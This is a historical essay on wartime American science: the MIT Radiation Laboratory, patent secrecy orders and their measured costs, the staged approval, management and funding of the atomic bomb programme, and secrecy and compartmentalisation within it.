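On 4 January 1941 a radar set on an MIT roof picked up echoes from buildings across the river, and in March the staff flew one in a bomber. The laboratory had more than 1,000 employees by the end of 1942 and nearly 4,000 by August 1945.

Inside the laboratory, people shared what they knew. Unlike Mary Anne Bufard in the Oak Ridge laundry, new recruits were told what their workplace was for once they had signed a secrecy agreement. Any member of staff could take a technical problem to Isidor Rabi, the head of research. When the director, Lee DuBridge, reorganised the laboratory in 1942, he made the groups that designed components work closely with the groups that built whole radars. The two learned a good deal from each other, though they also quarrelled.

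The restrictions applied mostly to exchanges between the laboratory and the outside. OSRD applied the need-to-know rule to whole organisations, so its divisions could tell each other only what the work required. The NDRC rejected a suggestion to spread the microwave work across several universities, partly because this would have made coordination and security harder. Keeping thousands of people in one place allowed them to talk to each other while sending less secret information by post.

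The Army and Navy both kept permanent offices at the laboratory, and by early 1945 about fifty officers visited on an average day. The staff also tried to work out for themselves what the forces would need next, and DuBridge recalled that they often had to work hard to persuade the forces. OSRD learned to send scientists out with new equipment, because military testers working alone tended to misuse a device and conclude that it was no good.

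Manufacturing was harder than expected. The scientists had planned to give companies a working model to copy, but a faithful copy often performed worse than the original. Companies therefore sent engineers to the laboratory to learn about a set before they built it. When the armed forces could not wait for a factory, the laboratory had a small number of sets built by hand. For example, General Electric could not deliver a new long-range warning radar before 1945, so the only sets of that type used during the war were five handmade ones.

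The laboratory developed more than 100 types of radar and, according to MIT News, designed almost half of the radar that the Allies and their enemies deployed in the war.

That can only be right for American radar. MIT Lincoln Laboratory values production from the Radiation Laboratory's designs at $1.5 billion, and the American forces bought a little over $3 billion of radar altogether. That total is still well above the atomic bomb project's entire budget, while the Radiation Laboratory's research cost only about $100 million.

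MIT Lincoln Laboratory also credits airborne radar with the turnaround in the war against German submarines, which sank 117 Allied ships in November 1942 but only 9 in September and October 1943 combined. Radar certainly helped, since aircraft carrying it destroyed 25 submarines in those two months. But the Allies were also reading German naval signals and had more escorts by then, and we can't tell from these figures how much each factor contributed.

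### What patent secrecy cost

The government also imposed secrecy on inventors outside OSRD. From July 1940 the US Patent Office could order an applicant to keep an invention secret and withhold the patent for as long as it saw fit. Applicants could not appeal, and disobeying could mean two years in prison. Officials from four agencies reviewed the applications. A recommendation from any one of them was enough to impose secrecy, but all four had to agree before the Patent Office lifted it, so orders tended to stay in force.

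In *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*, Gross (2022) studied what happened to these inventions. The Patent Office issued about 11,200 secrecy orders during the war, covering roughly one application in 25. In computing and communications, which included radar, the share reached between a quarter and a third. On 30 November 1945 the office cancelled nearly all the orders at once, leaving fewer than 800, mostly on nuclear patents.

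Officials had picked out the more important inventions for secrecy, so comparing secret patents with ordinary ones would be misleading. Gross instead relied on the mass cancellation of secrecy orders, which meant that an order on an application from 1940 could last five years, while one on an application from early 1945 lasted only months. For each filing year, he compared secret patents with others in the same technical class, then checked whether the difference depended on how long the secrecy had lasted. He measured later invention by citations in newer patents to older ones.

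For inventors without OSRD contracts, longer secrecy did reduce follow-on invention. Relative to comparable patents, secret patents from 1945 were nearly 15 per cent more likely to receive a later citation than those from 1940, which had been hidden longer. Patents that officials had considered for secrecy but left open showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that secrecy was the cause. The gap appeared in patents filed three or four years afterwards and then faded, so the long-hidden inventions missed an early round of follow-on work but were not permanently lost. Gross found no effect for OSRD contractors, possibly because they could get permission to share inventions with military suppliers and already had the government as a customer.

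Firms that received many secrecy orders also moved away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Small firms and those without OSRD contracts reacted most. Gross also found signs of delayed sales. Du Pont's product catalogues for 1944 and 1946 contained almost none of the chemical terms that first appeared in secret patents, compared with about a tenth of the terms from other new patents. By 1949 there was no clear difference.

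The orders seem to have kept ideas out of print. New technical words from secret patents did not become more common in books and other patents until 1945. But other wartime restrictions ended at about the same time, so the orders may not fully explain the delay. Word counts also don't measure what spies found out.

Gross's results are good evidence that long secrecy delayed follow-on work by ordinary companies, but they do not measure the total harm. American patents listed citations only from 1947, so his main measure misses anything patented earlier, although a check using new words in patent titles gave similar results. A firm that stopped patenting may have kept inventing and relied on trade secrets. Gross left out the Manhattan Project's patents, and he did not measure what scientists lost when their own project kept them from talking to colleagues. Nobody knows what Germany or Japan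 would have done with the 11,200 applications, so we cannot say whether the orders were worthwhile.

### Why radar needed no hidden towns

The existence of radar was not worth hiding from Germany, which had working sets of its own when the war began. The Allies could still protect details, such as the wavelength of a new set or the design of the magnetron, but not for long, because the Germans might recover a set from the wreckage of a bomber lost over Germany. The laboratory therefore kept improving its designs, so what the enemy learned was often soon out of date.

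Radar also needed no equivalent of the enrichment plants. Existing electronics companies and hundreds of subcontractors could make most of it. One subcontractor, a manufacturer of car locks, produced the metal tubing that carried microwaves. A supplier like that could do its job without understanding the whole set, but the people who used radar had to know a good deal about it. The forces needed to train large numbers of operators and mechanics, and the scientists needed to hear from them what went wrong. Moving the laboratory to a remote desert would have made this harder and taken the scientists away from the ships and aircraft they used for tests.

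Work on jamming enemy radar needed tighter security, because an enemy who knew how a set would be jammed could change the set. Partly for this reason, OSRD moved the work in 1942 from the Radiation Laboratory to Harvard, in the same city, under a separate contract. The staff eventually grew to about 800.

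## The American bomb programme: decision, command and industry, 1939 to 1945

From the summer of 1940, Bush's organisation also ran the government's uranium research, which made little progress for more than a year. Roosevelt heard the first warning about atomic bombs in October 1939 but did not approve the construction of plants until June 1942. Slow decision-making at the White House does little to explain the delay, since Roosevelt had approved Bush's committee in less than ten minutes.

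### The Uranium Committee

In August 1939 Szilard helped Einstein draft a letter warning Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium now looked probable and that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable. Einstein also believed that the German government was supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, a Wall Street economist who advised Roosevelt informally, did not see him about the letter until 11 October. According to *The Manhattan Project*, Roosevelt was noncommittal at first and worried about finding the money, but Sachs won him over at breakfast the next morning. Sachs later recalled Roosevelt agreeing that the aim was "to see that the Nazis don't blow us up". At this stage Roosevelt only wanted to know whether such bombs were worth worrying about.

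He appointed a committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, to find out. Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources, but it also faced a real scientific obstacle. By March 1940 physicists at Columbia University and the University of Minnesota had proved that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. This was encouraging for nuclear power, but a bomb needed fast neutrons, and nobody could test how uranium-235 behaved with those until somebody produced an enriched sample.

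Frisch and Peierls lacked the same measurement that month, but they guessed the number and finished the calculation, while the Americans waited for the experiment. Ord is harsher, and writes that the Americans did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it. On either account, nobody in Washington had a feasibility finding to act on.

In April 1941 Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences to review the uranium work, and Arthur Compton, a physicist at the University of Chicago, chaired the review. Compton's *Report of the Uranium Committee* listed violently radioactive materials first among the possible military uses of fission, as a kind of poison to use against the enemy. James Conant, the president of Harvard and Bush's deputy, wanted to shelve the work until after the war. This was sensible given what he had been told, because radar was likely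 to help within a year or two and needed many of the same physicists.

Bush's rule against foreign-born members did not help either, because it kept Szilard and Fermi off the committee. In *Proposed Conversation with Bush*, his notes for a meeting, Szilard (1944) complained that administrators had crippled the work from the start by their attitude to the scientists, and that America had presumably lost its early lead. He was wrong about the lead, which was enormous by 1944, but his criticism of the administrators had some merit for the first two years.

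### Oliphant's visit

The British had sent Briggs the MAUD Committee's minutes and reports, and were puzzled to hear almost nothing back. At the end of August 1941 Mark Oliphant flew to the United States, officially to discuss radar. By his own account, quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Mark Oliphant*, he visited Briggs and learned that this "inarticulate and unimpressive" man had put the reports in his safe without showing them to his committee.

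Oliphant then spoke to the committee himself. Samuel Allison, a physicist who was there, remembered that he plainly said "bomb" and told them to stop working on power plants. He also told them that a bomb would cost $25 million and that Britain did not have the money. (The final cost was about 75 times as much.) Oliphant went on to see Fermi, Conant and Ernest Lawrence, the inventor of the cyclotron, who became one of the most vocal advocates of a bomb. By the end of September Conant had changed his mind. "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first," he said, as quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Moving Forward* (2014). He added that nothing significant would happen without a total effort.

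Briggs may have delayed the programme by a few months by keeping the British findings in his safe. Bush had already ordered his own review by then, and Americans had been in touch with the MAUD Committee since the autumn of 1940, so the British conclusions would probably have reached him soon anyway. The Department of Energy gives most of the credit to the MAUD report, which contained a plan for producing a bomb by scientists whom Bush, Conant and Roosevelt all respected. More time was lost earlier, because nobody on the American side attempted a calculation that two men in Birmingham completed without any equipment.

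### What Roosevelt approved, and when

Once Bush was convinced, the programme moved from research to construction in about eight months. Roosevelt and his advisers approved it in stages, and it matters which stage one calls the decision to build the bomb.

| Date | Who approved | What Bush could now do | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1939 | Roosevelt | Nothing yet: Briggs's committee was to study uranium | Very little |
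| 9 October 1941 | Roosevelt | Speed up research and find out what a bomb would cost, but not start production | No fixed sum |
| 16 December 1941 | Top Policy Group | Plan the engineering and build pilot plants | $4 million to $5 million |
| 11 March 1942 | Roosevelt | Prepare to hand the work to the Army | No fixed sum |
| 17 June 1942 | Roosevelt | Start building plants, with the Army in charge of construction | $85 million |
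| December 1942 | Roosevelt | Build full-scale plants by three methods | About $400 million in total |

Bush went to the White House on 9 October 1941 without waiting for Compton's committee to finish checking the British conclusions. According to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*, he stressed how uncertain everything was. Roosevelt told him to move as fast as possible, but not to go beyond research and development without coming back to him. Roosevelt also restricted policy questions to a small group under his own leadership, which historians call the Top Policy Group. Its other members were Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the Army's chief of staff George Marshall, Bush and Conant.

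The physicist Cameron Reed notes that the official historians of the Atomic Energy Commission date the fundamental decision to this meeting. That seems too early, because Roosevelt had expressly held back production, and production set the United States apart from the other countries with research programmes.

Compton's committee reported on 6 November, estimating the critical mass at 2 to 100 kilograms and the cost of separating enough uranium at $50 million to $100 million. The mass range was very wide, but it included the true figure for a bare sphere, about 46 kilograms. The actual cost was nearly nine times the upper estimate, though the British estimate was much further off. Fakley finds it surprising that the committee left out plutonium, which scientists at Berkeley had discovered months earlier.

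Historians usually say that Roosevelt returned this report on 19 January 1942 with a handwritten note that read "V.B. OK" and advised Bush to keep the report in his own safe. Reed thinks the month on the note could equally be "Jun", which would make it the reply to a later and much more expensive plan. He gives good arguments for both readings. Bush had certainly not waited for the note before going ahead, and Reed admits that settling the date would change little.

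On 6 December 1941, the day before Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, Conant told the uranium scientists that there would now be an "all out" effort, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's official account of 1945 by the physicist Henry Smyth. American entry into the war therefore did not cause the decision to speed up the work, although it must have made later decisions easier. On 16 December the Top Policy Group approved Bush's plans for pilot plants and agreed that the Army should take over when full-scale construction began.

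In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that a bomb would be more powerful than he had thought, would apparently need less material and was more certain to be possible (Bush 1942, *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). He attached a list of 26 contracts worth only $2.6 million in total, the largest of which was $400,000 for 30 tons of metal. Roosevelt replied that time was "very much of the essence" and agreed to give the work to the War Department, provided that it could keep the secret (Roosevelt 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). His note did not mention any plants or sums of money, which he approved three months later.

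In May Conant counted five methods of making bomb material that seemed about equally likely to work, and estimated that taking all of them to production would cost $500 million. He also asked whether atomic bombs would decide the war or merely supplement other weapons. If they were decisive, there was virtually no limit to what the government should spend, but nobody knew whether they would be.

On 17 June Roosevelt initialled the covering letter of a plan by Bush and Conant for $85 million of construction. One of their arguments was that if a competent group of scientists thought four different methods would work, the enemy could surely succeed with enough time. Their fear of a German bomb therefore grew as American prospects improved, but this reasoning held only if Germany could find the factories and the money, which Bush and Conant had no means of knowing. They also warned that the programme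 was certain to interfere with other war work, and proposed starting with the parts that would interfere least.

By December the estimated cost had risen again, to about $400 million. The new Military Policy Committee gave this figure in its *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (1942), but admitted that nobody could yet estimate the amount "even approximately". The estimate rose because scientists now thought an efficient bomb would need 25 kilograms of material, up from 5 to 10 in June, and because the planners still had three methods when they had hoped to be down to one or two. The eventual cost was nearly five times the new estimate. The committee's forecast of timing was much more accurate. It saw a good chance that production would begin before or during the first half of 1945.

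Roosevelt therefore never had to decide all at once whether to spend $1.9 billion on a bomb. He might well have refused if Bush had asked him for that much in October 1941. Each approval funded work that made the next one easier to judge, but it also left the government with more to lose by stopping.

### Groves and the priority system

The Army set up the Manhattan District within its Corps of Engineers in the summer of 1942. On 17 September Stimson put Brigadier General Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon, in charge of all the Army's work on the bomb. When Bush met Groves, he found him brash and asked another general who he was.

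The next day Groves sent his deputy to buy 1,200 tons of uranium ore that a Belgian mining executive had shipped to the United States. The day after that, according to the Department of Energy, Groves called on Donald Nelson, the head of the War Production Board, which decided whose orders factories had to fill first. Groves had already written a letter for Nelson to sign. When Nelson resisted, Groves said he would go to the president.

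The Manhattan District's own history of procurement (1947) records that in September 1942 Groves obtained the power to give AAA, the highest priority rating, to any individual item that would otherwise arrive too late. The project as a whole was rated AA-3, the same as other war construction, and did not reach AA-1 until July 1944. The Joint Chiefs of Staff were reserving AA-1 and AA-2 for programmes such as landing craft and aircraft, and an unexplained building project with either rating would have attracted attention. Ord, by contrast, writes that the project received an AA-1 rating in September 1942.

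Most of the District's orders waited in the same queue as everyone else's, and Groves moved one to the front when it was holding up the work. Early in 1943 the District needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80 per cent of the company's orders already had an AA-1 rating, so the District raised its own order to AAA. Other agencies had to justify each AAA request in detail, which the District could not do without revealing what it was building. Its liaison officer in Washington instead made the decision and reported it within 24 hours, a power no other agency had. By March 1946 the District had used this power for a little over $77 million of orders, about 4 per cent of the project's cost.

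Even a high priority rating did not always get the project the materials and tools it needed. The magnets for the electromagnetic plant required more copper than the Manhattan District could take without disrupting shell production, so the Treasury lent it about 14,700 tons of silver to use instead. Early in 1944 Los Alamos wanted seventy machine tools that manufacturers could not deliver for four to six months. Officers learned that an aircraft factory on Long Island was losing its contracts, and stationed a man there to stop other agencies from taking its tools first.

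Groves answered to the Military Policy Committee, whose three members were Bush (with Conant as his alternate), General Wilhelm Styer and Admiral William Purnell. The committee set policy, which Groves carried out, and reported to the Top Policy Group. After the Army also took over the research contracts from OSRD in May 1943, Groves was responsible for the ore, the factories, the pace of bomb design and the security of the whole project. Ord thinks Groves's ability was among the programme's most important resources. It is hard to separate his ability from his authority, but the colonel who ran the District before him also had the president's approval and did not get a letter from Nelson.

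The Army left the running of the plants to private companies. In November 1942 a review committee of industrial engineers urged it to hire an experienced company for each plant and give that company full responsibility. The chemical company DuPont took on the plutonium plant and built it at Hanford in Washington State. The difficulty with reactors was liability, whereas radar contractors had bargained over patents. The Military Policy Committee told Roosevelt that there was a very slight chance of an accident that would destroy all life over a large area, and that people might also sue many years later over injuries that were hard to disprove. It recommended that the government pay for all the work and cover any damages, terms without which no private company could sensibly have accepted the risk.

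### Several routes at once

Three of Conant's five methods enriched uranium (the centrifuge, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation), and the other two made plutonium in reactors that used graphite or heavy water. Conant feared that dropping any of them might cause a serious delay, and he thought Germany might be ahead. The United States therefore chose parallel development, funding several methods at once because nobody knew which would work.

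Suppose that each route independently has an even chance of delivering in time. The chance that at least one of $n$ routes succeeds is then $1 - (1/2)^n$, which is 50 per cent for one route, 87.5 per cent for three and about 97 per cent for five. The first few extra routes therefore raise the chance of success much more than later ones do. In practice the routes were not independent. When the estimate of the material needed for a bomb rose in late 1942, all of them became slower and more expensive.

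The centrifuge was the first of the five routes to be dropped. By December 1942 it looked the least promising, and the Military Policy Committee cut it back to limited research. This was the wrong choice. After the war, small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States made centrifuges work with fairly minor changes, and Ord puts their efficiency at about 50 times that of the other methods. He thinks the wartime engineers had settled on a basic design too soon. Funding five routes does not help much if each team stops looking for better versions of its own.

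The review committee also had a low opinion of the electromagnetic method. It calculated that producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 units, and recommended a pilot plant of 110 to make samples for physicists. It ranked gaseous diffusion first, but the diffusion plant fell behind because engineers struggled to make a barrier that had fine enough holes and could survive the corrosive gas. The Army expanded the electromagnetic plant far beyond the pilot, at a final cost of $478 million, and for much of 1944 the plant was the only large source of highly enriched uranium.

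Late in the war the managers realised that the enrichment methods did not have to compete, because they worked best at different stages. They had neglected a fourth method, thermal diffusion, because it could not reach weapons grade. But it worked well for the first stage, so they built a plant for about $16 million and fed its slightly enriched uranium into the other plants. Nobody had planned this benefit when they decided to pay for several methods.

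The project spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite did not work in the reactors that would make plutonium. Graphite did work, and Fermi's team in Chicago used it for the first self-sustaining chain reaction in December 1942, about six months after Roosevelt had approved construction. The more serious problem was that reactor plutonium turned out to be too impure for a gun-type bomb, so the designers had to turn to implosion, which some of them had already been considering. Ord suggests that if physicists had foreseen this at the start, they might have abandoned plutonium altogether, so not knowing may have helped the project.

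By August 1945 Hanford had supplied the plutonium for the New Mexico test and the Nagasaki bomb, while Oak Ridge had supplied enough enriched uranium for only one bomb, which was dropped on Hiroshima. In hindsight, the United States could have skipped enrichment and still had a bomb that summer. But in 1944 nobody knew whether implosion, which the plutonium bomb required, would work, and physicists trusted the uranium design enough to use it without a full test.

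### Where the money and the difficulty lay

By Ord's count, the United States spent about $15 million on the bomb before September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the three years afterwards. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* breaks down the programme's total cost to the end of 1945.

| | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | $1,188 million | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | $390 million | 21% |
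| Raw materials such as uranium and graphite | $103 million | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | $74 million | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% |
| Government overhead | $37 million | 2% |
| Heavy water plants | $27 million | 1% |
| Total | $1,890 million | 100% |

(Ord's shares for Oak Ridge and Hanford are slightly lower, partly because he adds $76 million for modifying and supporting the bombers. Brookings appears to give that figure in 1996 dollars, which would make it about $7 million at the time.)

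More than half of the programme's spending came in 1944, when it took 0.4 per cent of national income. That was a lot for one project, though not for a country at war. The whole programme cost as much as nine days of American war spending. The government spent somewhat more than that on small-arms ammunition and three times as much on tanks. At the peak, the project's contractors employed 125,000 people, about one American worker in 500. Conditions were bad and many people left, so around half a million worked on the project at some point. About two thirds of the labour went into construction.

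These figures help explain why Groves needed the power to obtain supplies ahead of other war programmes. The United States could easily afford the bomb, but the project needed particular machine tools and electrical equipment that shipbuilders and aircraft makers needed at the same time.

Wellerstein (2013), in *The price of the Manhattan Project*, argues that the bomb was more an industrial problem than a scientific one. About 80 per cent of the money went on producing uranium-235 and plutonium, and nearly three quarters of the total went on plant rather than running costs. The government was paying mostly for a system for making bombs, rather than for the first few bombs themselves. Oppenheimer made a similar point to Congress in 1945: "if there had been only scientists, there also would be no atomic bomb."

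Ord agrees about the money but points out that spending understates the importance of the work that depended on insight. All the scientific research came to about 8 per cent of the cost, but no government could have hired many more first-rate physicists during the war, whatever it paid, and radar needed them too. He doubts that the implosion bomb would have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. Los Alamos took only 4 per cent of the budget, but if its scientists had failed at implosion, the $390 million spent at Hanford would have produced plutonium that nobody could use in a bomb.

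## Secrecy inside the American bomb programme, 1939 to 1945

Physicists, beginning with Leo Szilard, were asking each other to keep quiet about atomic bombs several years before the US Army became involved. After Szilard thought of a chain reaction in 1933, he took out a patent to give himself some control over the idea and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. In 1935 he suggested that nuclear physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries show dangerous results only to each other. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, leading British physicists considered secrecy alien to science and suspected that Szilard wanted the patent for money. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the versions he had in mind before anyone discovered fission.

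### The physicists censor themselves

When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep the research quiet, and Fermi replied "Nuts!" Szilard also had to convince Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose group in Paris was equipped to test whether fission releases neutrons. He wrote to Joliot-Curie on 2 February, warning that a chain reaction might lead to bombs and promising to cable if his colleagues agreed on any restrictions. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris. He mentioned his work on fission and asked for help for a refugee scientist, but said nothing about secrecy. The French waited several weeks for Szilard's cable, assumed he had given up, and announced in *Nature* in March that fission does release neutrons.

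Fermi and Szilard had meanwhile found the same thing at Columbia University. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into the rest of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay publication. Fermi disliked this but accepted the majority's decision. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Physicists would keep sending papers to journals, which would record who had made each discovery first but delay printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

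Two prominent British physicists backed the plan, a rival group in Washington promised to hold back its future papers, and the editor of the *Physical Review* joined in. Niels Bohr went along too, although he doubted that anyone could keep important results from military experts.

Joliot-Curie refused. He first replied that the proposal was very reasonable but too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. This was a misunderstanding, since that group had seen only a few delayed neutrons, too few to sustain a chain reaction. Szilard explained the difference, and Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish anyway. On 22 April *Nature* printed his team's estimate that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. (The true figure is about 2.5.)

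The French believed in open science, but they also stood to lose credit, and perhaps funding for nuclear power, if somebody else published first. Szilard's answer was that any laboratory that broke the agreement would stop receiving the others' results. But this threat only worked if the French believed that the others would stay silent, and as far as they knew, the plan came from two refugees with little standing. Weart thinks they might have taken it more seriously if it had come from Fermi or Bohr.

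The April paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own authorities. Weart calls the failure of Szilard's plan disastrous, which may be too strong. *Nuclear Fission* (1986), a study of reactions to the discovery, describes the possibility of a bomb as common knowledge in 1939. Ord adds that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of the chain reaction within about a week of one another. Silence would probably have gained some months, but it might have delayed the British as much as the Germans.

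Szilard made more progress towards secrecy in 1940. Scientists in Britain, France and Germany had stopped publishing on fission when the war began, but Americans had not. Szilard asked Lyman Briggs's Uranium Committee to act, and proposed a fund to compensate young physicists who gave up publications they needed for their careers. In April an admiral at one of the committee's meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

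Szilard had already held back his own reactor calculations when he asked Fermi not to publish a measurement showing that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which meant that graphite would work in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but this time George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, sided with Szilard. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that reactors would produce the element later named plutonium, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it.

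In June two Berkeley physicists published their discovery of neptunium, the first step from uranium to plutonium, without seeing its connection to fission. Other scientists, some from Britain, protested. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send him every paper on fission. His committee would let harmless papers through and circulate the rest to a small number of researchers. The journals would eventually publish the withheld papers with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within a few weeks the arrangement covered all American fission research, although the government had no part in it.

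Breit's offer on priority was much like Szilard's in 1939, so it can't explain why Breit's attempt succeeded. But Germany was now defeating France, and Breit needed only American editors to agree. Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

The graphite measurement was probably the most valuable result withheld. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But Ord points out that Soviet scientists had openly published on how well graphite and heavy water slow neutrons, and that the countries that needed this information seem not to have noticed. The neptunium paper had no immediate effect either. Withholding Fermi's paper was still sensible, because it would have been harder to overlook. According to Ord, the silence also alerted the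 Soviets, who worked out that the Americans must be building a bomb when the names of well-known physicists disappeared from the journals.

*New report* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2015) notes that people cite Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the risk. His efforts at secrecy narrowly failed in 1939 but succeeded in 1940.

### "Absolute secrecy"

The government introduced its own secrecy rules gradually. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, the National Defense Research Committee copied the Army's and Navy's regulations in 1940. The committee's sections had to classify sensitive material, obtain clearances for their staff and compartmentalise information.

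Early in 1942 the Navy refused a security clearance to Arthur Compton, one of the most important scientists in the programme, because it considered petitions he had signed too radical. Vannevar Bush overruled the Navy in a letter of 28 February, which Wellerstein found in the archives. Bush argued that the press and the journals had already speculated about fission so much that nobody could keep the subject as secret as he would like. He added that a physicist of doubtful reliability could say what he liked outside the programme but would be under oath and observation inside it. Bush wrote that if a bomb became a practical prospect, it would be wise to bring in and control "practically every physicist in the country" who knew the subject, but he did not think that time had come.

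Security officers usually keep unreliable people away from secrets. Bush's reasoning for bringing them into the programme makes sense when they already have the dangerous knowledge and the government needs their skills, but a disloyal physicist learns far more inside the programme than outside it.

General Leslie Groves later took the same risk with Oppenheimer, who had given money to communist causes and whose wife was a former communist. In July 1943 Groves ordered that he be cleared "without delay", because the project could not do without him. One investigator suggested giving Oppenheimer bodyguards who would also watch him. The project could spare others. The Berkeley laboratory dismissed several employees suspected of passing information to the Soviets, and the Army drafted some of them into posts where it could observe them. Wellerstein writes that Groves had Rossi Lomanitz, a student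 of Oppenheimer's, sent to the Pacific war on fairly weak suspicions.

Eleven days after Bush's letter, Roosevelt demanded "absolute secrecy" as a condition for handing the work to the War Department, but he did not explain what he meant. Over the following years, Wellerstein writes, officials interpreted the demand as a mandate for unprecedented secrecy, in which even the existence of a secret project was secret. Roosevelt had not weighed the drawbacks of each new restriction, and the phrase gave Groves little reason to do so.

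### The working rules

The Army's need-to-know rule limited people to the classified information their jobs required. Wherever possible, they worked in small teams that could not inspect or discuss one another's work. Managers also divided up the plants' blueprints so that no one person could learn much about the whole. They asked manufacturers not to make and assemble equipment in the same place, and they split orders for raw materials among several suppliers.

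The programme used code names for places, materials and people. Los Alamos was Site Y, plutonium was 94 and Arthur Compton was A. H. Comas. Niels Bohr, who had escaped from occupied Denmark, was Nicholas Baker. Security agents guarded him and his son.

Because workers did not know what they were protecting, few could tell what they needed to be careful about. Security officers therefore appealed to patriotism and loyalty to the soldiers at the front. At the electromagnetic plant, officials also gave employees a plausible but false account of the process and its product. They said they were sharing it only to help people do their jobs, which must have made it more convincing.

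In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy, uranium, heavy water or cyclotrons. Compliance was voluntary, and Groves had feared that the request might do more harm than good, presumably because every editor in the country would learn from it which subjects were sensitive. The Army's censors read about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Near Oak Ridge and Hanford, the censors let local papers report such things as the government's land purchases. Thousands of people already knew about these, so a sudden silence would have attracted more attention.

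Groves also built up a counterintelligence service with eleven branch offices. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, painters or gamblers to follow suspects, and used hidden recording devices. At Los Alamos, censors read everyone's personal mail from December 1943. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman remembered them removing a shopping list from one of his wife's letters because they suspected it was a code.

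### Oppenheimer's rules at Los Alamos

Groves first wanted to run Los Alamos as a military laboratory and put the scientists in uniform. Oppenheimer was willing, but many of the people he was trying to recruit were not, and Groves gave way. They settled on tight controls around the laboratory and fairly free discussion inside it.

Oppenheimer set out the internal rules in a June 1943 memorandum. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, people could see written material if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily. The rules did not restrict conversation, though Oppenheimer urged everyone to think before speaking. Groves asked whether people could do their jobs without a piece of information, whereas Oppenheimer asked whether it would help them do their jobs better. Oppenheimer also recognised that people may guard a secret better if they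 know why it matters.

Groves complained that the weekly colloquium let people discuss too much of the overall project. Oppenheimer defended it as good for morale, and they agreed to admit scientific staff but not technicians. Groves still banned discussion of production schedules and of the engineering at Chicago and Oak Ridge, although the bomb designers badly needed this information.

Contact between laboratories required written agreements. In June 1943 Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer listed the information that the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could exchange, and the people who could exchange it. They allowed only exchanges that would benefit both laboratories. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a chosen group leader had to travel to Chicago.

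### The danger at Oak Ridge

Early in the enrichment work, chemists at Oak Ridge kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, even with written instructions from Los Alamos. The physicist Emilio Segrè asked to visit and watch them work. The Army objected that its policy was to keep information about Los Alamos in one place, but eventually agreed. Richard Feynman recalled that Segrè saw workers wheeling around a large container of uranium dissolved in water, and that when they told him they planned to handle the purified uranium the same way, he asked whether it would explode.

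The Army had considered the danger of an accidental chain reaction, but judged it by the amount of uranium-235 needed for a bomb. Officers knew roughly what that amount was and that the plant would never hold that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium-235. Feynman put the dangerous amount in water at about a hundredth of the amount needed otherwise. An accidental chain reaction in a tank could have killed everyone nearby with radiation, though it would not have destroyed a city.

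Two groups at Los Alamos calculated safe quantities, one for solutions and the other, Feynman's, for dry powder. Feynman then toured the plant and found more hazards, including large stacks of boxes on opposite sides of the same wall. The remedies were as simple as adding cadmium to the solutions to absorb neutrons and keeping the boxes further apart.

A colonel wanted Feynman to give the Oak Ridge staff safety instructions without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that they could not follow a set of rules unless they understood the physics behind them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would otherwise accept no responsibility for the plant's safety. Oak Ridge listened to him, according to the chemistry blog Chemjobber (2013).

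Feynman told the story decades later, and he was fond of stories in which officials look foolish. But the problem he describes is a general one with need-to-know rules, because the person who decides what each worker needs to know may not know enough to decide. The officers could not see that the chemists needed to know about slow neutrons, because the officers did not know about them either.

### What compartmentalisation cost

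Szilard claimed after the war that compartmentalisation had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. He told Congress that the facts needed to see that uranium-235 was a practical explosive had been available, but in different compartments. He may have been partly right about 1940 and 1941, when Briggs kept the British reports in a safe. But Briggs's committee had also failed to attempt the calculation that Frisch and Peierls had finished in Birmingham, and better communication alone would not have fixed that. Groves's much stricter rules came only after Roosevelt had approved the plants. From then on, much of the timetable depended on the speed of construction and enrichment, so freer discussion among physicists would have saved less time.

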